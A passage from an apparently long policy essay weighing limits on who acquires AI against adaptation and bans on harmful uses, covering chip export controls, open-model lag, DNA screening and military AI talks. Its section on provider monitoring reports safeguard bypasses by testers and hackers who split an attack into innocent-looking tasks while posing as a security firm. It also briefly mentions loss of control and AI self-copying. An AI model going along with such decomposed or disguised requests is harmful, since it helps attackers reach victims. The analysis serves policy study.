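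She accepts most of the case for non-proliferation. AI may soon make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release new biological weapons, some groups would attempt such attacks, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. But she rejects trying to deny criminals the models that would help them indefinitely, whether by tracking chips, guarding weights or adding safeguards. She thinks a serious attempt would fail and would also damage people's freedom.

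### How fast the cost falls

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of falling training costs. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about three each year. Mosaic was selling its services, and its claim was not an independent measurement. But by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

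Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls each year by a factor of 3 to 60, a range too wide to settle how long denial can last. Researchers usually compare models from different years that get similar test scores, and they often have to guess how much computing power a developer used. They also have to decide what to count. A small model that learned by imitating a large one seems to need very little computing power if researchers leave out what was used to train the large one.

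Suppose that training a flaw-finding model costs $100 million today. The table shows how many years that cost would take to fall to various lower amounts, at four rates within Barnett's range. Each figure is the logarithm of the total fall divided by the logarithm of the yearly fall. A thousandfold fall at a factor of 6 a year takes log 1,000 ÷ log 6, or 3.9 years.

| Factor by which the cost falls each year | Years until $1 million | Years until $100,000 | Years until $10,000 |
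|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The same arithmetic shows how long a control can delay the spread of a capability. If a government makes computing power ten times as expensive for a gang, the gang has to wait for the cost to fall by a further factor of ten. That takes 2.1 years if costs fall by a factor of 3 each year, but less than seven months if they fall by a factor of 60.

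These figures cover only the computing power for one successful training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. They assume that developers share their methods or that others rediscover them, and that costs keep falling at the same rate from $100 million to $100,000. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on a test may also do worse against a real substation. These limitations suggest that a gang would have to wait longer than the table indicates to train its own model, though it wouldn't need to train one if someone else published one.

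### How long before anyone can download it

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (June 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open-weight models are only six to nine months behind the frontier. Earlier estimates were similar or shorter. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. That December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a gap of four to eight months.

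Each figure summarises performance across many tasks, so open models' lag could be longer or shorter for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. Test scores may also overstate the ability of models trained to do well on the tests. Still, the lag is a matter of months in every figure. Even at the fastest rate in the table, the cost of training takes 1.7 years to fall to $100,000, so a gang could probably get a published model before it could afford to train its own.

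Anthropic announced its flaw-finding model Mythos in April 2026. If Lambert's lag holds, an open model of similar ability would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. Stimson expects one within a year. This is an extrapolation that depends on what developers choose to do. The lag could grow, even as training keeps getting cheaper, if China adopts its draft licensing rule for exporting weights or if companies decide they earn more by keeping their best models private.

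### Using the time

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring disease. She offers these as sketches because she isn't an expert in either field.

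Toner supports two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is a limited, targeted effort to delay wide availability. She sees value in the usual practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later, and doesn't mind if people call that non-proliferation. The other is better forecasting, which lets preparation start earlier. AI companies have begun trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. When OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had begun.

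Bernardi and colleagues had developed a more general framework a year earlier. They trace harm from AI through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Acquisition controls act on the first two stages. Adaptation means reducing the damage from the last three, without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They compare the two approaches to climate policy, which tries both to cut emissions and to prepare for a warmer world.

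They divide adaptation into three kinds of measure. For an electricity company that faces a gang with a flaw-finding model, these might be:

- **avoidance**, which makes the attack harder to attempt or more costly for the gang, for example through agreements that let police pursue it across borders
- **defence**, which makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example through repaired software and warnings shared between companies
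- **remedy**, which limits the damage from a successful attack, for example through spare equipment, rapid repairs and compensation

Remedy matters most if a government is unsure about everything else. A spare electrical transformer helps after any attack, whether the attackers used an AI model or an employee's stolen password. Remedies also leave the model available to people with good uses for it, whereas blocking its knowledge of viruses may hinder students and medical researchers as well as terrorists. Bernardi and colleagues call this a trade-off between use and misuse.

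The framework from Bernardi and colleagues helps people find measures but doesn't show that the measures would be enough. They make no claims about how likely the attacks they describe are, or about the merits of each response. Spare electrical transformers would not help much against a new pandemic, where the remedy might be to give millions of people a vaccine that nobody has developed yet.

The launch of Mythos shows that a company can create a buffer but others can waste it. According to Stimson, Anthropic first gave the model only to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies so that they could find and repair their own flaws. But software companies already struggle to keep up with reports of flaws, and Mythos adds new reports faster than it helps anyone resolve them. The US government also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the agency that helps protect the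 country's infrastructure from cyberattacks. Stimson accepts that the temporary restriction may have been right but warns that restrictions can draw money and attention away from repairs.

### US chip controls from 2022 to 2025

US export controls on AI chips are the main real-world test of limiting who acquires AI. They aim chiefly to keep China behind at the frontier, so Toner's objection to denying criminals a fixed capability doesn't apply. But even this easier task has required increasingly broad rules.

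On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule restricting exports of advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rule defined an advanced chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so the US company Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These calculated about as fast as Nvidia's best chips but exchanged data more slowly, which made them legal to sell until the bureau changed the definition a year later.

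The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were also smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the trade. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of them to China, which the company denies.

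Chinese companies could also rent access to the chips instead of smuggling them. The 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand then moved to countries near China, where data centres bought the chips and rented out their computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips.

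The Biden administration responded in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have applied worldwide. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the world's AI should run "on American rails". Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the rule combined limits on destinations, volumes and users, and covered some model weights as well as chips. Of its three tiers of countries, close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most of the world, including Brazil, could buy limited quantities, and China and other states under US arms embargoes were largely shut out. Exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models also required a licence, but the rule exempted published weights.

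In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, the bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Nvidia had also opposed it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such pressures to erode any export control, including pressure from companies that want to sell and protests from excluded states. The episode shows that a worldwide licensing regime can collapse before it starts, but it provides no evidence of whether one would have slowed the spread of AI, because the government never enforced the rule.

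The government has since both loosened and tightened the controls. In January 2026 it loosened its policy on selling some powerful chips to China. In May it issued guidance that a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad needs a licence just as its parent does, according to Tolomia's (2026) summary in Quartz.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally extended US export controls to the renting of advanced chips. Its licence requirement covers foreign data centres that serve companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and starts at 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance).

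The bureau calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. The threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore equal to about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order without a licence.

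A cluster of 750 chips is very small by frontier standards. Toner writes that the largest clusters may contain hundreds of thousands. Running for a year at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 chips could perform nearly 10^25 operations, about a tenth of the threshold in China's draft rule on exporting model weights. But at that speed they could repeat the training of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, in 12 days.

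If Toner is right, the bureau would have to keep lowering such a threshold to deny the same capability. If the computing power needed for that capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, then in three years 28 chips will be able to do what 750 do today, and the bureau would have to require licenses for rentals of as few as 28 chips. At a factor of 16, it would have to require them for rentals of less than one chip. If the bureau only wants to keep Chinese companies from building the very best models, it can leave the threshold roughly where it is, because those models will need large clusters for as long as developers keep scaling up.

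The threshold counts computing power at one data centre or at linked ones that share work, so a Chinese company might stay below it by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but much better for running many copies of a finished one. The rule is therefore likely to limit training more than use.

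Enforcing the rule requires companies to look past their direct customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule covers a data centre whose customer trains models for a Chinese company, even if the customer isn't Chinese. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve such companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. In four years, the focus of the controls has moved from where a chip is going to who owns the customer of the company that rents it.

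It isn't clear that the bureau has the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress hasn't passed. The bureau also maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, which the National Law Review expects will surprise many companies that thought they were obeying the law. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, according to Dechert, so details may change.

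The rule separately requires licences for Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, but exempts companies with US parents from this requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these five countries because it sees an unusually high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to forbidden users. They bring the number of countries that need such licences to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The bureau also threatens import restrictions and further controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The United Arab Emirates needs licences too, but the bureau presumes that it will approve them.

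Singapore's government replied that it does not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help US officials carry out checks, though Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. Wong's explanation is that most sales recorded in Singapore involve chips that ship directly to other countries. That may be innocent, but it makes Singapore's sales records a poor guide to where the chips are.

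Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply with the rule. Shortly before it appeared, he had said they would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Malaysia has a lot at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and said China would take necessary measures to protect its interests.

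The rule also burdens people who are not suspected of any wrongdoing. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, the industry adviser Matthias Hendrichs expects companies with Chinese links to face delays of months on new projects. He says the rule will also affect telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips, but will have less effect on firms that rent from US cloud providers. It thus pushes countries such as Brazil towards renting from American companies, which suits Washington but deepens the dependence that many governments want to avoid.

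### How much have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from the companies they target. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. According to The Tech Portal, Chinese AI companies were trying in November 2026 to secure computing power in overseas data centres before the remote-access rule arrived. They probably would not have rushed to do so if chips made in China were as good and as plentiful as those abroad.

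Yet DeepSeek trained V3, the model that brought it close to the frontier at the end of 2024, on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. This mainly shows that a gap in a rule can let a rival acquire what it needs before officials close the gap. It is only weak evidence that strict controls would fail, because the controls weren't strict when Nvidia sold the chips, and it doesn't support the claim that Chinese developers can do without advanced chips.

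Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of several months roughly shows how far behind Chinese developers are. But they might have been behind anyway, because US companies started earlier and spent more. The controls may also have pushed China to build its own chip industry faster, which would make later controls weaker. The evidence suggests the controls caused some delay, but doesn't show whether the delay is weeks or years. It also strongly contradicts the idea that the controls have kept capable AI out of China.

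### When a delay is worth having

A delay of months can still save lives. An electricity company with 300 vulnerable substations might be able to repair ten a month. If a model that can find their flaws becomes widely available in nine months, the company will have repaired 90. A six-month delay would let it repair another 60, some of which may supply hospitals, but only if it has hired people to make the repairs. Supporters of export controls and supporters of adaptation can therefore agree on a short delay, provided that someone also pays for the repairs.

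Another reply to Toner is that the newest capability always stays scarce, so perhaps defenders with a newer model can protect everyone from criminals with an older one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of adaptation. But some defenders, such as a company in Brazil, may not be able to use the newer model. Even with access, defenders have to turn its advice into repairs or vaccines, which may take longer than the criminals need to attack.

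Very fast progress would weaken adaptation more seriously. Suppose open models stay nine months behind. If AI's skill at finding flaws doubles every 18 months, defenders have nine months to prepare for half a doubling, but if it doubles every three months, they must prepare for three doublings in the same time, perhaps while also facing a new biological threat. Toner writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" in a world where several such threats arrive within a few years. A buffer could also disappear suddenly if someone found a way to make existing public models much better at hacking.

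Supporters of strict non-proliferation could say that their approach is most needed when AI progress is fast. But if progress is fast because developers need less computing power every month, chip controls also lose their effect sooner. Slowing the leading developers would then help by giving defenders and regulators more time. That is a different policy from keeping others from catching up, and it would require the United States and China to accept limits on their own companies.

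Toner also excludes the danger that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Societies have usually adapted when bad people got more powerful tools, but they have no experience with machines smarter than people, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work here. Since this danger would probably arise first at the frontier, where training still takes enormous numbers of chips, her argument is compatible with strict controls there. She thinks, for example, that location trackers and similar chip features might help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI, though she is pessimistic about them as a defence against terrorists.

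She suspects that many people who call for non-proliferation are at least as worried about losing control of AI, and expect progress to be so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly. When she presses them, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two before open releases, better protection against Chinese theft, and time for defenders to prepare. That position is close to her own but much harder to reconcile with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which she reads as an attempt to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

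## Can harmful uses be banned without limiting access?

If a dangerous capability spreads within months, governments will have to rely heavily on rules about what people do with it. Many of these rules already exist. For example, shutting down someone else's power station is a crime almost everywhere, with or without AI. The harder task is to enforce the rules against a gang in another country or a government that wants to break them.

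A regime that limits use must define what it prohibits, detect violations, identify the person or state responsible, and impose consequences on them. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the necessary capabilities, uses them to cause harm, and faces a response. They observe that societies mostly act late in this chain, since police spend more effort finding and punishing criminals than stopping people from obtaining tools. Officials who act late have more facts to consider. An investigator who finds a ransom note can tell that the hacker was a criminal, whereas an AI company asked for ways to hack a network often cannot tell whether the request comes from a criminal or a security professional.

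### Defining the prohibited ends

A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons could copy the general-purpose criterion. It would forbid anyone to use AI to design, make or release a germ or toxin without a medical, protective or other peaceful justification. A vaccine developer in São Paulo could ask a model how a flu virus might evolve, while a terrorist who asked the same question to build a weapon would break the rule. The ban would add little for states, because a government that develops a biological weapon with AI already violates the Biological Weapons Convention.

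Inspectors can check whether the quantity of chemicals in a stock fits its stated purpose, but an AI model's answers have no equivalent quantity to check. According to Anderljung and Hazell, the search for toxic molecules at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran on a six-year-old laptop, using public data and software. Its list of 40,000 candidates would look the same whether the person holding it was developing antidotes or planning an attack. An inspector would have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the laboratory had declared the work and what materials it had bought.

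For attacks on civilian infrastructure, the owner's consent is a clearer test than purpose. An electricity company may hire professionals to break into its own substations, and unlike a gang, they can produce a contract. But the laws of war sometimes allow an army to attack a power station that supplies enemy forces, if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Governments would have to decide whether a ban on AI-assisted attacks should repeat those laws or go further.

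They would also have to decide whether to ban breaking into computer networks or only causing damage. In February 2024, US agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese state had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied involvement. A ban only on causing damage would not cover such access, while a ban on breaking in would also cover ordinary espionage, which no major power seems willing to give up.

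| Task | Biological weapons work | Attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Define | No peaceful justification | No consent from the owner |
| Detect | Suspicious requests to a model; orders for DNA or equipment; an outbreak | Suspicious requests to a model; signs of intrusion; a blackout |
| Attribute | Genetic analysis, purchase records, informants | Traces in software and networks, intelligence |
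| Impose consequences | Prosecution, sanctions, a complaint to the UN Security Council | Prosecution, sanctions, countermeasures by the victim state |

### Monitoring by AI providers

A company that offers a model as a service can vet its customers, filter their requests, and keep records for the police. Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging customers by their behaviour over many requests, since a single request may be ambiguous. They also advise keeping some detection methods secret, because users who know them could evade them.

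Early filters were crude. When Anderljung and Hazell asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, it refused. Safeguards have since become harder to defeat, but in December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around those of every system it tested. Experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, which would discourage a casual user more than a determined terrorist.

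Monitoring can catch skilled attackers but still be too late to prevent all harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers had divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to work for a security firm. Anthropic noticed, closed their accounts and warned the victims, but the hackers had already broken into a few of the targets. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not easily check its claim about who was responsible.

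Providers cannot monitor how people use a model on their own computers, and those users can remove its safeguards. A ban that depends on providers to detect violations therefore requires some limit on who can hold the weights of dangerous models, even if anyone may use them through a service. Such a ban also would not restrain a government that trains and runs its own models.

### Screening orders for DNA

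Someone who has designed a pathogen with AI still needs physical DNA, which laboratories commonly order from specialised companies. These companies can check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan want trusted experts to test this screening by trying to get around it, and they favour using AI to judge how risky new compounds are.

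Such tests have found serious gaps. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless on their own. Two years later, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make the toxins, so some of the designs the software missed might have been harmless.

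Screening also has to be nearly universal, because a terrorist can order from any company that does not screen. The US government has recommended screening since 2010, but by 2025 no American law required every seller to do it. An international regime could oblige each country to regulate the DNA companies on its territory. Such regulation would do much less to stop a state's weapons programme, which could make its own DNA.

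Screening also controls acquisition, though of DNA rather than AI. Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise restrict chemicals more than information about them. People who want to leave AI models available may therefore have to accept tighter limits on other things. Attacks on power grids are harder to control this way, because a gang needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

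### Criminal law

Criminal law can punish people whose attacks fail. In the United States, breaking into a computer network can carry up to ten years in prison, and the law often covers attempts. Criminal law can also distinguish people who share information from people who help with an attack. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. A similar law for AI would cover someone who knowingly helped a terrorist use a model to design a nerve agent, but not a chemistry tutor.

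Before anyone can be punished, police must identify the culprit and then reach them. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. An expert panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. That attack involved a handful of letters in one country, and it could be even harder to identify who released a pathogen that had already spread around the world.

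Cybercriminals often live where the victim's police cannot arrest them. Brazil has joined the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty under which countries outlaw computer crimes and help one another investigate them, but Russia has not. If a gang in Russia attacked a Brazilian electricity company, Brazil would depend on Russia's goodwill to have the gang arrested.

The law can influence companies as well as criminals. Anderljung and Hazell cite an American law that lets cardholders dispute fraudulent credit card charges above $50. This gives banks a reason to invest in security. The liability that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose for AI developers might have a similar effect, but only where a court can trace an attack to a particular service.

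### Responsibility of states

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its officials do, and for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its control. If a gang merely operates from its territory, the state's duty is weaker and less certain. In 2015, government experts from countries including the United States, Russia and China agreed on norms for cyberspace, under which states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, or damage another country's critical infrastructure in violation of international law. The UN General Assembly endorsed these norms, but they are not binding in themselves.

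In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. A year later they caused another blackout in Kyiv. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers with these attacks and others, including NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Russia denies responsibility, and its constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens. The United States and other governments had also imposed sanctions. Investigators can evidently attribute even sophisticated attacks, but this took them years, and the consequences did not stop Russia from attacking Ukraine's grid again during the full-scale war. The Security Council could not force Russia to stop, because Russia has a veto.

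AI did not cause these blackouts, but it may make attribution harder by helping more groups carry out attacks this sophisticated. At the moment, though, the larger weakness is in punishing attackers once they are identified. Sanctions might cripple a small state that used AI to attack a power grid, but a permanent member of the Security Council with nuclear weapons could probably endure them.

### Attempts to limit military uses

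Governments have discussed several limits on how armed forces may use AI. None of those in the table is a binding treaty.

| Initiative | What it would limit | Legal status | Who stayed out or objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | AI control over the decision to use them | Political commitment | Russia and other nuclear-armed states were not part of it |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Careless development and use of AI by armed forces | Political commitment | China and Russia |
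| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | AI uses and behaviours that are too dangerous to allow | Appeal by individuals and organisations | No government is bound; the US rejects centralised global control of AI |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Weapons that attack without human approval | Still under discussion | The US, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules |

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Leaders gave up little by making these promises, because few would want to hand such a decision to a machine. The promises still allow AI to analyse the warning data on which a president would act, and neither the United States nor China can check the other's systems without seeing some of its most closely guarded secrets.

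The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree to test military AI, have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left that out. The declaration may improve practice among armies that already want to be careful. But it does not ban any weapons or set up inspections, and China and Russia, the two countries that most worry US officials, have not endorsed it.

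In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. The possible red lines include uses, such as mass surveillance, and behaviours, such as an AI system copying itself without permission. Banning such behaviours goes beyond controlling use, because it might require developers to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it.

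### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The most developed negotiations concern weapons that select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely operated drone is not such a weapon if a person still selects the targets and decides to attack, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI. The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use.

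Governments have discussed further rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. Before their review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

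Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Washington proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported. The conference ended early on 21 November, after a night of argument over a few words.

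The members agreed to give the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The obstacle in Geneva was therefore more the rule that lets a few military powers hold up the other states than a lack of support.

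Some observers told Reuters that states should consider negotiating elsewhere. After the 1980 convention produced only partial limits on landmines, a group of governments separately negotiated a complete ban in 1997. More than 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave, mainly because they feared Russia, which was still free to use mines. An autonomous weapons treaty that the main military powers did not join could also set a standard that many states follow, but members with a dangerous neighbour might leave it.

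Even in these talks, few people want to limit use alone. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the development and use of other autonomous weapons. The UN human rights office warns that without a ban, armed groups and criminals may find it increasingly easy to get autonomous weapons that target people. But nobody is asking armies to give up AI in general, so a treaty could ban a class of weapons and still let hospitals and businesses use the same models.

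Compliance with a ban on harmful uses would be hard to check. Experts cited by IBTimes UK say there is no evidence yet that anyone has used fully autonomous lethal weapons, but activists told the Associated Press that armed drones capable of striking on their own have already been deployed in a few conflicts. Public information often does not show how much a person was involved in an attack, since a destroyed vehicle looks the same whether an operator approved the strike or a program chose the target.

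### Why compliance is hard to verify

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that whether states can agree to control a technology with civilian and military uses depends on how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart ("distinguishability") and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology ("integration").

When military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, states need more intrusive inspections to detect cheating. When a technology is in use everywhere, inspectors who come to check one weapon may learn about many other weapons and commercial products. States can often manage either problem alone, but when both occur, the inspections needed to detect cheating would reveal more than states will accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control.

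| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range rockets since 1970 | Modest prospects: warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects: nuclear technology | Dead zone: cyber weapons, modern drones |

Long-range rockets show how a change in technology can make agreement easier. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles. US officials therefore wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, armies were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The two governments could then agree to limit missiles without inspections on the ground. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to missiles and space rockets becoming easier to tell apart, rather than to better spy satellites.

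Space technology changed in the opposite direction. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon, but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

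Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because enrichment serves both reactors and bombs. But nuclear technology has relatively few uses, so an inspector who visits an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or submarines. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal its industrial secrets. But it also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, and it later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

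Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 periods in the history of 24 military technologies. By their own scoring, 23 strongly support the theory, one gives moderate support, and five neither support nor contradict it. The coverage is impressive, but the same two researchers judged how distinguishable and how widely used each technology was, and how well each outcome fitted the theory. Some cases are also weak evidence. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support because states never agreed to limit them, but states may have had little interest in doing so. The exception in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections and was violated on a large scale by the Soviet Union.

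They expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The software in a military system may look much like civilian software, and any sign of its purpose may lie deep in the code. An inspector who could read that code might learn how other weapons or commercial products work. This reasoning fits a general-purpose model running in a government data centre, but perhaps not every use of AI. Inspectors could examine a missile that uses AI to choose targets without seeing the army's other AI systems, though they might still need to read the missile's software to know whether it waits for human approval.

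The lack of a clear line between civilian and military AI therefore complicates both kinds of regime. Denying Brazil a model that could help its army may also deny it to Brazilian hospitals. But if Brazil may keep the model only for civilian use, other countries have no easy way to check whether it complies.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities, by watching for the effects of actions instead of inspecting what everyone owns. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done. States might not be able to tell who caused a blackout, or whether a person chose the target of an air strike, even if they knew who carried it out. If someone released a pandemic virus, even a correct attribution would come too late for most of the victims.

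### When is a ban on use not enough?

Anderljung and Hazell argue that restrictions on capabilities are easier to justify when later measures don't work well enough, the possible harm is severe, and it is possible to restrict the capability without much effect on legitimate users. Nuclear weapons clearly meet the first two conditions, since nobody can reliably stop a nuclear attack and punishing one could lead to a larger war. A restriction could limit who may use a model as well as who may hold it.

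They also propose a way to estimate whether a restriction does more good than harm. It multiplies four ratios:

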